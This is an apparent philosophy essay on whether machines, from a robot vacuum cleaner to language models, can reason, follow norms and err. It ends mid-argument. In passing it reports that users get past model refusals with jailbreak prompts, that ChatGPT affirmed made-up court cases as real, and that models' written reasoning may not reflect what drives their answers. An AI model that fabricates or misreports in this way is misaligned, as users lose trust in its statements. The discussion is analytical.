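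The anxious student's beliefs had meaning, but he wasn't reasoning when they made him feel ill. So the robot may not have drawn a conclusion even if D and U are meaningful. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2014) proposes a further requirement for inference, his term for reasoning that changes one's beliefs. According to this *taking condition*, someone who infers a conclusion takes the premises to support it, and draws it because of that. The student doesn't think an unopened textbook is evidence of illness, so he fails the condition.

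The obvious way to satisfy it would be to have a belief about support. An engineer could add one to the robot's memory:

T₁: D and D → U together support U.

But T₁ is only another string, and it does nothing until the program acts on it. If using T₁ requires an inference, then by the taking condition the robot also needs

T₂: D, D → U and T₁ together support U,

and then T₃, without end. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made a similar point in a dialogue of 1895. However many strings of this kind the memory holds, none of them will add U.

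Explaining taking as rule-following doesn't help if following a rule means intending to do what it says. To follow modus ponens, a woman would have to reason that if her premises have the right form, she should draw the conclusion, that they do have that form, and that she should therefore draw the conclusion. That is itself a modus ponens inference, so she would need to have followed the rule already. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* treats this regress as one of two main problems for explaining rule-following by intentions, and Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian, calls it vicious.

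The robot avoids both regresses because its modus ponens instruction is part of the running program, so nothing has to read the instruction and infer what to do. People must avoid them in some similar way, since any finite reasoner has to move at some point from premises to a conclusion without consulting a further statement that the move is allowed. The regress therefore removes one reason to think that human reasoning involves something a machine could not do. It also makes it harder to say how reasoning differs from mere causation, in people or in machines.

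Some philosophers respond by giving up the condition. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that a person can infer a conclusion without representing that the premises support it. She may have to treat them as supporting it, but only in the trivial sense that she draws the conclusion from them. In a later paper, Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences in which an adult seems to have no such representation, though she could form one if she stopped to think.

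*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes replacing the condition with a different puzzle for theories of inference to solve. Saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, which is known as Moore's paradox. Drawing a conclusion while judging that one's premises don't support it is odd in a similar way. The robot shows no sign of this oddity, since an engineer could store "D and D → U do not support U" and the program would still add U.

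A less demanding standard concerns only the kind of step involved. Millière and Buckner describe *bare inferential transitions*, a notion from the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. In such a transition, a system applies a logical rule to representations with a sentence-like structure, in the same way whatever they are about. Writing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" out of habit doesn't qualify, because the habit is tied to those words. The robot's step qualifies if its strings represent anything. Neural networks may be able to learn such steps. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, a network learned to trace the values of variables through short programs. It began with shallow shortcuts and ended with a procedure that did not depend on the particular variables or values, though it remains open whether this was a bare inferential transition in the full sense.

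### Broome's answer to the regress

John Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, agrees with Boghossian that reasoning is rule-following, but he explains rule-following without appealing to a further inference. He holds that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to do a certain thing and for doing it to seem right in relation to the rule.

Someone asked to pick any number may say 125. If she is then asked for 67 + 58, she will say 125 again, but this time the answer will seem right to her in relation to the rules of addition. For Broome, being open to correction is an essential part of something's seeming right, and no special feeling is needed. She is disposed to stop regarding the answer as right if she checks it and it no longer seems so, even if she is too confident ever to check. Someone who answers 9 × 6 from memory can check the answer by subtracting 6 from 60, whereas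 a number picked at random gives her nothing to check.

Broome's account allows for bad reasoning, since a person can still be reasoning when she follows a good rule incorrectly or a bad rule correctly. The robot that concludes that its dock is unplugged every time charging fails might therefore be reasoning, although its rule is fallacious. The reasoner also doesn't need to have any thought about what she *ought* to believe. Broome compares her to someone who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement. Stepping on a line seems wrong to him, though he may think he has no reason to avoid it.

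The account also extends to action, which Boghossian deliberately leaves aside. When a person intends an end and so intends the means, it is hard to find anything that corresponds to taking premises to support a conclusion. For example, "I will finish the room" is not evidence for "I will recharge". But the person can still follow a rule that leads from intending the end to intending the means.

As described so far, the vacuum cleaner does not meet Broome's requirement. If a memory fault makes the program write V, "the vacuum bag is full", in place of U, nothing in the program is disposed to remove the mistaken string. Suppose the program also has a routine that labels each new string with the premises and the instruction that produced it. When the owner presses a button marked "check", or when a scanner reading conflicts with the string, the program reruns the instruction on the same premises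 and deletes the string if the result differs. The robot then has at least a simple version of the disposition Broome describes.

One could object that seeming right is an attitude, and that a routine for deleting strings is not. Broome does say that seeming right gives the act a "personal endorsement". But he also says that causal processes below the level of the person determine what seems right to her, just as they determine how her fingers move when she signs a letter. A causal explanation of the checking routine is therefore no objection to it. Broome does assume that theoretical reasoning starts from beliefs, so the dispute about meaning still matters, but an engineer could try to build a machine that meets his other conditions.

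### Acting for reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker (2018) defines an action as behaviour that can be explained in two ways. One explanation describes a mechanism, such as an animal's chemistry or a machine's algorithm. The other gives reasons that we can reasonably attribute to the agent. Biology explains why a mosquito bites, but it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger first. A hiccup has no reasons behind it either. But if a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, we can explain this both by his nervous system and by his having often heard that it works. His reasons can be poor, as long as they are coherent enough to explain what he did.

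Hooker applies this to a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. Its owner asks why, and it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that washing dishes would make the rust worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until it had a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if she can regularly get answers like these, it is rational for her to regard the robot as an agent, even if she knows its program and could calculate everything it will do. He contrasts his view with Dennett's suggestion that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.

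The vacuum cleaner's message about the hall door gives a very simple reason, but the robot couldn't go on to explain how it knew or why it wanted to reach the dock. A more talkative robot might give a false explanation. A faulty timer might have kept it from the dishes while a separate program composed a plausible story about rust. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the written reasoning of language models can have little to do with whether their final answers are correct. Some models performed better after training on reasoning traces that were invalid or nonsensical. An explanation by reasons is true only if those reasons made a difference. The owner could test the story about rust by having the robot's joints coated against it and seeing whether the robot then washes the dishes.

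Hooker's definition doesn't require that the agent could have acted otherwise. Pierce (2006), in *Is The Concept Of Rational Agency Coherent?*, goes further, arguing that a concept of rational agency that presupposes freedom of action is incoherent. She replaces it with "rational reagency", meaning behaviour that is a reasoned response to an existing state of affairs. In her account, reasons become actual or hypothetical causes, and norms become conditional statements with an unstated goal, such as "if the whole house is to be clean, recharge before the battery dies". On this view, a fixed program doesn't disqualify the robot, because people also only respond to their circumstances. However, a thermostat responds to an existing state of affairs too, so Pierce still needs to explain what makes a response reasoned.

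One possible standard for reasoning is *weak reasons-responsiveness*, which Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets it if, in at least one other possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. Sekatskaya thinks current language models arguably qualify, since they have to balance honesty against helpfulness, much as a person does when a friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as recognising a reason.

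### The argument that optimisers cannot follow norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that an important class of machines could never meet such a standard. The argument is mainly about language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. One can reconstruct the argument in six steps.

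1. To be governed by a norm, a system must treat some acts as impermissible, and not merely as costly. Sarma calls this *incommensurability*.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if going on has the highest expected value. Sarma calls this *apophatic responsiveness*.
3. In a "constitutive" optimiser, the maximisation of an objective function settles every change of state. Language models trained by this method are constitutive optimisers.
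4. Such a system puts all values on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
5. Such a system always produces its highest-scoring output. A violation counts as a low score to steer away from, and never as a reason to stop.
6. Therefore these systems cannot be governed by norms, and are instruments rather than agents.

Sarma supports the second step with a regress much like Boghossian's. A monitor that has to infer that something has gone wrong relies on the abilities that may be failing, so it would need another monitor to check it, and so on. Sarma concludes that the monitor must work without inference, as pain does when a person pulls her hand off a hot stove. Sarma's legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the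 cases were real, it replied that they were. On Sarma's account, it had no way to stop when it lacked evidence.

The third step is the most doubtful. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Sekatskaya likewise criticizes those who confuse a training objective with the mechanism that training produces. They object to the claim that language models only predict the next word, but the point applies equally to rewards. A model trained as Sarma describes doesn't need to calculate a reward when it answers a question. It runs the trained network, which could in principle contain a mechanism that blocks certain answers whatever their other merits.

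Sarma relies on much the same distinction to keep the argument from applying to people. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive fitness, and people also pursue money and status, so it might seem that they can't follow norms either. Sarma replies that evolution built mechanisms that work by their own logic without calculating fitness, including parts of the brain that can override the pull of a reward. This is a good reply, but a defender of language models can say the same about the mechanisms that training builds.

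The third step still fails if people and machines are both called "optimisers" in a looser sense. Even a stone is an optimiser if its score is 1 whatever happens, and Sarma accepts that even self-sacrifice can be redescribed as maximising something. The argument therefore requires the strict sense, in which a system determines each step by maximising, and anyone making it must show that a trained language model works that way.

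Sarma's best evidence is that users can get past models' refusals with cleverly written prompts, known as jailbreaks. This suggests that the refusals are strong preferences and not fixed boundaries. But people also abandon their principles under pressure, and Sarma says they had the capacity to stop and failed to use it. Sarma's different verdict on models depends on a claim about their inner workings that jailbreaks alone can't establish.

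### Would a hard constraint be enough?

Suppose that the vacuum cleaner must never drive over the edge of the stairs. An engineer could subtract 1,000 points for doing so, but then the robot would go over for a gain of 1,001. She could instead remove every forbidden action before the program compares scores:

a* = argmax EU(a), for a in P,

where P is the set of permitted actions, and the robot stops if P is empty. It still picks the best permitted action, but no number of points will buy a drive down the stairs. In the terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it violates continuity, because no chance of a prize, however large, makes up for any chance of the forbidden act. A single scale of utility can't represent such preferences, so the fourth step fails for this robot. The fifth fails too, because the robot can stop.

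Sarma objects to a related design, *lexicographic ordering*, in which a system attends to a second goal only after it has dealt with the first. Sarma argues that the system must decide when it has done enough for the first goal, and that it then begins to trade that goal against the second. The objection has some force when the robot is uncertain. Its edge sensor is imperfect, so every movement on the landing carries some risk of a fall. If it refuses all risk, it will never clean the landing, and if it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of falling, it is trading a little safety for a clean floor. But people make similar trades. A woman who would never run someone over to save ten minutes still drives to work, knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing someone. If incommensurability rules out such trades, very few people meet its requirements.

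Sarma's other objection is that a filter attached to an optimiser manages it from outside, as a guard manages a prisoner. This objection resembles looking only at the man in the Chinese room and ignoring the rest of the system. In the human case that Sarma describes, one part of the brain also overrides another, so a constraint can't be disqualified just because it is a separate component. Sarma's better reason is that a filter blocks the items on a finite list, while someone who understands a norm can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw. This is a real weakness of simple filters, but the range of cases a component can handle is a matter of degree, whereas Sarma holds that a system either has the capacity to be governed by norms or lacks it entirely.

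A machine with a hard constraint therefore falls outside the proof, but the constraint doesn't show that the machine is an agent. Sarma allows for this by conceding that whether a mixed system has a genuine alarm of the required kind is an empirical question about its design. A sensor wired to cut a robot vacuum cleaner's motors at the top of the stairs meets most of Sarma's requirements for such an alarm, because it detects a boundary and interrupts the robot directly, yet few people would say that it makes the robot an agent.

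Only Searle and Sarma offer arguments that rule computation out in principle. Searle's covers every program, considered purely as a program, while Sarma's covers only machines that settle every step by maximising. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger at 20 per cent battery because of a single line of code does not work this way, so Sarma's proof doesn't apply to it. Broome, Hooker, Pierce and the defenders of bare inferential transitions each set a condition that a machine might meet. It is less clear whether a machine could meet Boghossian's. If a built-in rule can count as taking the premises to support the conclusion, the robot may already do so. But if taking must be a further thought about the premises, the regress is as much a problem for people as for machines.

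## Does rationality lie in the capacity for logical thought or in its use?

The robot vacuum cleaner runs its modus ponens instruction only when its scanner detects a shut door. On most evenings every door is open and the instruction never runs. If this instruction makes the robot a reasoner, is it a reasoner only for the few milliseconds when the instruction runs, or at all times, because the instruction could run?

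The old definition of human beings as rational animals covers people even when they are asleep or reasoning badly. Likewise, a thing passes the capacity test if it can think logically, whether or not it does. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "can", because in some sense a computer fresh from the factory can do whatever any program can do.

### Knowing grammar while asleep

The Megarians, a school of Greek philosophers, held that a thing can act only while it is acting. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics Book 9*, replies that a builder would then lose his skill every time he stopped work and somehow regain it when he started again. People would go blind many times a day, and nobody sitting down could ever stand up. So capacities must exist even when nobody is using them.

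In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be a "knower". A man who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that human beings can have knowledge. A man who has learned grammar is a knower because he can use it at will if nothing prevents him. A man who is now recognising a letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle holds that learning changes a person but using what he has learned does not change him in the same way, and he thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house.

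A sleeping grammarian is at the middle level. The robot is too on an evening when every door is open, because its instruction is already in memory and will run if a door is shut.

Aristotle adds that people can acquire an ability like flute-playing only by practising it. A machine, however, can have an ability it has never used, because an engineer can give a second robot the same ability as the first by copying the first robot's program into it.

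### The power to heal or harm

Aristotle thought rational powers differ from other powers in having two possible results. Heat can only make things hotter, but a doctor's knowledge can produce health or disease, because understanding what health is includes understanding what it is to lack it. Heat has to act when it comes into contact with something it can warm. If medical knowledge worked the same way, it would make the patient healthy and ill at once, so something else must determine which result occurs. Aristotle says this is desire or choice. When a doctor decisively wants to heal and a suitable patient is present, she necessarily does so.

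Some machines have something similar. Suppose the robot has a route planner that estimates how much charge each route will use. The robot can use these estimates to save charge or, if someone changes its goal, to waste as much as possible. The single line of code that sends a simpler robot home at 20 per cent charge has only one result. The planner's choice follows necessarily from its goal and its estimates, but this is no objection, since Aristotle's doctor also has to act once she has the relevant desire and is in the right circumstances.

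Recent philosophers disagree about what makes a power two-way. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward describe a power to act or to refrain from acting, while Kim Frost describes a power to produce either of two contrary changes. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues that Aristotle had neither in mind. According to the paper, doctors strictly speaking exercise medical knowledge by thinking about health or disease. Ancient writers took health to be a correct balance of elements in the body. The countless ways to be ill have only the absence of that balance in common, so a definition of disease has to mention health. The same knowledge therefore covers both because of what health and disease are, not because of human freedom. Healing or harming someone requires further powers, including desire.

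If this reading is right, a machine could fairly easily have the knowledge half of a rational power. It is harder to establish whether a goal stored as a number in the robot's memory can play the role of desire. Aristotle thought that only living things have rational powers, and some philosophers still hold that only organisms have capacities at all. But Aristotle's restriction depends on his view that such powers belong to the rational part of a soul, so it has little force for anyone who rejects that view.

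### Ignorant John, Blanking John and Fluky John

When someone gets something wrong, it is often hard to tell whether he lacked the capacity to get it right or had that capacity and didn't use it. In *Rational Capacities*, Smith tries to explain the difference, which matters for responsibility. We blame a drinker who could have resisted another glass, but excuse one whose desire was irresistible.

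Hieronymi's *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007) examines in detail Smith's main example, a man called John who fails to answer a difficult question during a philosophical argument. In one version, Ignorant John goes home and learns the answer by reading some papers. In the other, Blanking John thinks of it on the drive home and can't believe he missed it. It seems that Blanking John could have answered when asked, and Ignorant John could not.

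Blanking John's capacity to answer doesn't seem to depend on his needing a smaller change in the world than Ignorant John. Suppose he blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than curing Ignorant John's ignorance, yet Blanking John still seems to have the capacity. Looking only at changes in their brains doesn't help either. Fluky John gets the answer in a flash and has no idea why it occurred to him. A tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might have produced the same flash, but it would not show that he was able to answer.

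Smith concludes that a capacity shows itself in "whole rafts of possibilities" and never in just one. Blanking John would have answered correctly if his opponent had worded the question differently, asked it at another time or changed its content slightly. Smith adds that these correct answers must have a common explanation in John's brain. John would lack the capacity if each answer came from a separate part of him dedicated to one exact wording.

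This last condition rules out Block's conversation machine, which stores a separate string for every conversation. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can test for the other conditions by shutting the bedroom door, then the kitchen door, then both. A robot with a general modus ponens instruction will reach the right conclusion each time, as long as its memory holds the relevant conditionals, but a robot with one line of code about the hall door will not. Smith's standard is also stricter than weak reasons-responsiveness, which requires a system to respond to reasons in only one other situation.

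Hieronymi accepts much of this as an account of the difference between the Johns, but denies that it gives John any control over whether he answers. Suppose she has a heart attack. In many similar situations she would not have had one, and the structure of her heart and blood vessels explains why. By Smith's analysis, she had the capacity not to have one, but it was not up to her whether she did.

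Hieronymi is concerned with blame, but her example also shows that a capacity can pass Smith's test without being rational. A robot's battery reliably holds its charge in a wide range of conditions because of its chemistry, and nobody would call this reasoning. Smith's analysis can show that a machine has a general ability to draw conclusions, but determining which abilities count as rational still requires an account of reasoning such as Broome's.

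### Is reason an added part?

*Additive Theories of Rationality* (Boyle, 2016) criticises the view that human beings perceive and desire much as other animals do, and also have a separate capacity to reflect on reasons, which they use to monitor and regulate what they believe and do. Boyle calls theories of this kind additive. An engineer who wants a rational robot might take a similar approach, starting with a cleaning program and then adding a routine that checks its conclusions.

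Boyle compares the difficulties of this picture to those that Descartes faced after separating the mind from the body. If perception and desire are independent of reason, it is hard to explain how reason can interact with them in the right way. It is also unclear why a person who oversees an animal's perceptions and desires should think of that animal as "I" rather than "it". Boyle prefers a "transformative" view, on which being rational changes what perceiving and desiring are.

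Marcus defends a version of this view in *Rational Agency*. A poker player deciding whether to call a large bet thinks about her opponent's body language and how he bet in earlier rounds. Most human actions involve no such deliberation, but Marcus holds that they manifest the same capacity. The player can usually say why she did something without observing herself, because doing it for a reason consists in judging that the reason makes it the thing to do. If so, a rational adult uses her capacity for reason in nearly everything she does, and the contrast between having it and using it matters less than it first seems. Marcus admits that the view still needs an account of what a dog is doing when it runs downstairs because its master called.

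A robot could have both the modus ponens instruction and the line of code that sends it home at 20 per cent. Even if it reasons about doors, it doesn't reason about when to dock, because the instruction plays no part in that. Marcus's view would presumably not count this robot as a rational agent, since its capacity for logic affects so little of what it does. A less demanding view could allow that it reasons about doors even though its charging is merely mechanical. On either view, its capacity for logic doesn't make its docking reasoned.

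Boyle's objections also apply less clearly to machines that lack this division into parts. In a language model, the same trained network can produce both an answer and a criticism of that answer, so it is not obvious that one part is supervising another.

### Every computer could run the program

If we set no limit on what a thing "can" do, the capacity view has an absurd consequence. Suppose some program really reasons. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so a laptop playing music could run this one. If whatever can reason is rational, the laptop is rational now, and so is every other computer with enough memory. Even a heap of sand would be rational, since someone could extract the silicon and make a computer from it.

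Aristotle's levels help to identify the mistake. The table supposes, for the sake of argument, that the trained model reasons when it is running.

| | What has to happen before it reasons | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping adult | She wakes up | Has learned |
| Infant | She grows up and learns from other people | Able to learn |
| Trained model, installed but switched off | Someone switches it on | Has learned |
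| Untrained network | Training adjusts the strengths of its connections | Able to learn, at most |
| Computer without the program | Someone installs the program | Able to learn, at most |

The easiest way to avoid the absurd consequence is to count only the middle level and above as rational. The sleeping adult and the switched-off model would then qualify, and the laptop would not. But this also excludes the infant, whom the old definition is supposed to cover. Including the infant but not the laptop requires some further difference between them.

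Nearness to reasoning, measured in time and effort, favours the laptop, because its owner could install the program in five minutes, while the infant needs years. Smith's kind of nearness doesn't favour the infant either. It holds a thing's internal structure roughly fixed and varies the questions, and neither the infant nor the laptop would answer any of them with its present structure.

Aristotle proposes a stricter limit. He says that earth is not potentially a statue, because it would first have to turn into bronze. Building materials are potentially a house only when nothing in them has to be added, removed or changed. The untrained network fails this test, because training changes the network itself. For Aristotle, though, a capacity is always a capacity to do something under certain conditions, so a builder without bricks still knows how to build. The switched-off model therefore passes,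 even though it needs electricity to run.

The laptop is a harder case. Installing a program changes only the contents of its memory, which change whenever the laptop does anything, so it is less clear that the laptop itself has changed. But learning grammar also makes only small changes to a student's brain, and Aristotle counts learning as a real change. The changes that matter are those that give the thing a new ability. Without the program, the laptop cannot answer questions about doors and docks, so the reasoner, if there is one, is the laptop with the program installed. For the same reason, a trained network stored as a file, with no computer to run it, is more like a set of instructions for making a reasoner.

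Aristotle also says that a thing that develops from within is potentially whatever it will become by itself if nothing external gets in the way. An infant becomes a reasoner in roughly this way, whereas an untrained network needs engineers to choose its data and run the training. But the difference between the infant and the laptop is only one of degree, because infants need people to talk to them, and engineers could build a robot that gathered its own data and retrained itself every night.

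### Do machines belong to kinds?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard includes infants in a different way. She is replying to the argument that moral standing cannot depend on rationality, because infants and some adults with severe impairments would then have no moral standing. Korsgaard says that an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a particular kind of creature. In her view, rationality is a way of functioning, in which a creature's parts work together to keep it alive and it makes its choices by reasoning. It is not a separate property, like blue eyes, that someone could lack without any other difference. A human being who is still growing or has suffered brain damage is therefore still a rational being, though perhaps one that cannot function well. A cat functions well without reasoning, so it isn't a defective reasoner.

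We cannot always tell which kind an individual belongs to. If someone's genes prevent him from ever being able to reason, why should we class him with those who can, and not as a creature of another kind? And if scientists found a way to make cats rational, would every untreated cat become defective?

These problems are worse for machines. Artefacts have kinds, but the manufacturer sets the standard for each kind. A robot vacuum cleaner that leaves the factory without its map memory is a defective example of its model because the design includes it. Relabelling laptops as reasoning machines that still need their software would not make them immature rational beings. In Korsgaard's account, the standard comes from how the creature itself functions, and a general-purpose computer is no more organised around reasoning than around playing music.

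A machine might still belong to a rational kind. Korsgaard has said that a conscious machine would count as an animal, by her definition, if its good and bad experiences guided it to pursue its own good. If it also kept itself going by reasoning, it might be rational in her sense even when damaged or half-built. Today's robots and language models don't maintain themselves this way, so the case for their rationality has to rest on what their current programs or trained networks enable them to do.

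### Right with one prompt, wrong with another

It is hard to establish whether a language model has the capacity for logical thought, because a small change in wording can affect whether it gets a problem right. Suppose someone tells a model that every box in the cellar is locked and that a certain box is unlocked, then asks whether the unlocked box is in the cellar. The model correctly answers no. When she asks again, adding a sentence about the weather and demanding a one-word answer, the model answers yes. It is then unclear whether the model can solve the problem.

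The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as roughly what one can do in favourable conditions, and performance as what one actually does when other factors interfere. Someone may fail to read a page because an object is blocking her view, but this doesn't show that she can't read. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that differences in how researchers give each a task can hide what they are able to do. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank similarly showed that a task's extra demands can conceal a language model's abilities.

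The model may therefore resemble Blanking John. Perhaps it can solve the problem but had no room to write out the steps because it was asked for a one-word answer. Or it may be more like Fluky John, and have answered correctly the first time only because the wording resembled a puzzle in its training data. The sentence about the weather would then have made the wording too different to match. We cannot tell which explanation is right from an error rate alone, since both could produce the same number of wrong answers.

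Smith's analysis suggests a better test, in which the experimenter replaces the boxes with bicycles, uses invented words, changes the order of the sentences and removes the one-word limit, but keeps the weather. The model probably has the capacity if it then succeeds almost every time and fails only when it has no room for intermediate steps, and probably lacks it if it succeeds only with familiar wordings. The experimenter would also need evidence that a common mechanism produces the correct answers, because a large collection of separate tricks could pass many of these tests.

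There is reason to expect separate tricks in some cases. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* suggests that learning a general, reusable procedure has drawbacks that may outweigh its benefits when there are only a few related tasks. A system that has met three kinds of puzzle might do well enough with a separate method for each. It would then have three narrow capacities and no general capacity for logic, so its failure on a fourth kind would be a failure of competence.

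The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone defending a model can blame every wrong answer on the prompt, just as an observer can always save the claim that a robot is rational by attributing another belief to it. To avoid this, the experimenter should say in advance which factor she thinks is interfering, then remove it and see whether the errors stop. She should apply the same rule to people. If the human subjects had pencil and paper while the model had to answer in one word, she can learn little from the comparison about which of them can reason.

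She must also check that her improved prompt doesn't do the reasoning for the model. Dropping the one-word limit removes an obstacle, like moving the object that blocked the reader's view. But if the prompt contains every step of the argument except the last, the model's success shows at most that it can take the last step. Aristotle's question about what has to be added applies here too, because the more of the argument the prompt has to supply, the weaker the evidence that the model already had the capacity.

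## Must a rational agent be able to act wrongly?

Suppose an experimenter gives a machine every version of a logic problem she can think of, and the machine solves them all. On Smith's analysis, this is very good evidence that the machine has a capacity for logical thought. But some philosophers hold that the standards of reason apply only to things that can violate them. If they are right, a machine that could never violate these standards would be neither rational nor irrational, like a stone.

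### Falling fruit and traffic law

Fix's *The Error Condition* introduces the condition that a principle is a norm for an agent's actions only if the agent can err with respect to it. The paper illustrates this by contrasting a law of nature with a traffic law. If a piece of fruit fell faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation would be false. A tourist who drives on the left along Route 66 breaks American traffic law without falsifying it, and the law still applies to him. The condition's better-known counterpart is the rule that "ought" implies "can", under which a principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent can follow it.

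The same sentence can state either a law or a norm. Suppose someone writes that the robot vacuum cleaner goes home when its charge falls to 20 per cent, and one evening it is still cleaning at 15 per cent. Her sentence was false if she meant to describe how the robot behaves, but if she meant to say what it is supposed to do, the sentence is still correct and the robot has gone wrong.

The error condition also helps explain what is wrong with the trivial utility function that gives a system a score of 1 whatever it does. No system could score 0, so "maximise this score" is not a norm for any system.

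A popular theory of rationality may have a similar fault. Suppose rationality requires only that people take the means to whatever ends they have, and that we infer a man's ends from what he does. He says he wants his tooth fixed, but he stays away from the dentist. We would then conclude that he most wanted to avoid the drill and that he acted rationally by staying away. We could explain any action this way, so nobody could ever be irrational. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, lists Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who argue that theories of this kind leave no room for irrational action. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

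The error condition is only a necessary condition, since even a washing machine can go wrong in some sense.

### Bad houses and bad actions

Korsgaard's own version of the condition is that a rational being must be able to disobey, resist or fail to follow any principle of reason. She writes that imperatives "are addressed to beings who may follow them or not".

Her theory of action makes this hard to accommodate. As a *constitutivist*, she thinks the nature of action determines the standards for acting well. Lindeman describes a common objection to this view. If the standards for a thing come from the kind it belongs to, it seems that no member of the kind could violate them. If following the principles of reason is part of what makes a movement an action, a movement that violates them is no more an action than a hiccup is, and a murderer could claim that he hadn't done anything.

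Korsgaard answers that a bad action is a defective action. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains Korsgaard's analogy with a house, whose purpose is to provide shelter. A heap of bricks is not a house, but a draughty house with a leaking roof is still a house, and it is a bad one when judged by the same purpose that makes it a house. According to Korsgaard, the purpose of action is to unify a person, so that she is the author of what she does and not just a place where impulses compete. Actions can do this more or less well. Garnett, reviewing the book in which Korsgaard develops this view, says that for her anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, but people can fail at what they are trying to do.

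Korsgaard names two such principles. The hypothetical imperative requires an agent to take the means to her ends. Kant's categorical imperative requires her to act only on principles that she could will as laws for everyone. To defend including the second, Korsgaard argues that a person who chooses between her impulses must be something over and above them, and that she cannot choose for a reason that would apply on only one occasion. The person's reasons must therefore be general, and Korsgaard takes this to commit the person to willing universal laws. If the argument works, every immoral action is to some degree defective as an action.

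This seems false of a poisoner who spends a year planning a murder and never wavers. Pauer-Studer objects that evil often involves careful reflection and that evildoers can be thoroughly unified agents. *Agency and Responsibility* argues that Korsgaard, like Kant, cannot fully account for individual responsibility. Defective action does seem to raise this problem, since the worse an action is, the less its agent is its author, and the less reason there seems to be to blame him.

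Korsgaard also suggests that a bad person governs himself by the wrong law. She borrows the idea from Plato, who compared defective souls with badly governed cities and described people ruled by honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession. This account fits the poisoner better, but Pauer-Studer points out that it undermines Korsgaard's argument for morality. That argument depends on the claim that the categorical imperative *is* the law of a self-governing will, which is false if a self-governing person can adopt some other law.

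Interpreters of Kant face a similar problem, because he identified the will with practical reason. According to Fix and Pendlebury's *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, many of them think he cannot have meant this, because it would make irrational and immoral action impossible.

### Three meanings of "can err"

The error condition is also less precise than it looks. Lavin (2004) distinguishes three interpretations of it in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*. We can apply them to the rule that the robot must not drive over the edge of the stairs.

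- *Logical*: an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it. It doesn't matter whether this agent could perform that action. A robot chained to the far wall could be subject to the stair rule, since driving over the edge would violate it. Nothing is subject to "drive over the edge or don't", because no action would violate that.
- *Weak imperatival*: it must also be possible for this agent to perform the action, for whatever reason. The chained robot fails this condition. A free robot meets it if it could miscalculate its distance from the edge, even if it never chooses to go over an edge that it has located correctly.
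- *Strong imperatival*: it must be possible for this agent to violate the principle through a genuinely practical error, and not only through a mistake about the facts. The robot would need to have the distance right, have the rule in its memory and drive over the edge anyway.

The strong condition entails the weak one, which entails the logical one. Fix therefore asks which is the strongest true interpretation. Lavin treats Korsgaard as the main defender of the imperatival approach and argues that only the logical interpretation is tenable.

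### Lavin's two arguments

The first argument is that constitutivists cannot accept Korsgaard's version of the condition. They hold that the capacity to act consists partly in the capacity to follow certain principles, which is supposed to explain why agents are committed to those principles. For example, someone who sets out to add two numbers is committed to the rules of addition because following them is what adding is. But if the capacity to act is equally a capacity to violate the principles, it supports following them no more than violating them. Lavin concludes that we can then no longer derive "an intelligible commitment simply to follow" them.

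Fix argues that if complying with a principle and deviating from it are two activities, as sitting and standing are, there are two ways an agent might be capable of both.

She might have one capacity for complying with a principle and another for deviating from it. She then needs to know which to use. Suppose someone tells her to use her capacity to comply. That instruction is another principle she can comply with or deviate from, so she again needs to know which capacity to use. All the advice she can get amounts to "comply or deviate", which nobody can violate, so by the error condition it is not a norm.

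Alternatively, she might have one capacity whose nature is both to comply and to deviate. The standard for exercising it well would then be "comply and deviate", which nobody can satisfy. Since "ought" implies "can", this standard is not a norm either.

Fix thinks this argument proves more than Lavin wanted. The logical interpretation also treats a violation as something an agent does, even if some other possible agent does it. So if the argument defeats the imperatival interpretations, it also defeats the logical one.

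Lavin's second argument concerns perfect rationality. Its example is a hypothetical woman who always acts correctly, and not by accident. She isn't a god, but became like this through upbringing and practice, and might have turned out differently. The argument has four premises.

1. If perfect rational agency is possible, an agent can develop her capacity to act perfectly.
2. If she does so, it is no accident that she acts correctly.
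3. If it is no accident, then error is not a live possibility for her.
4. If either imperatival interpretation is true, error is a live possibility for every agent.

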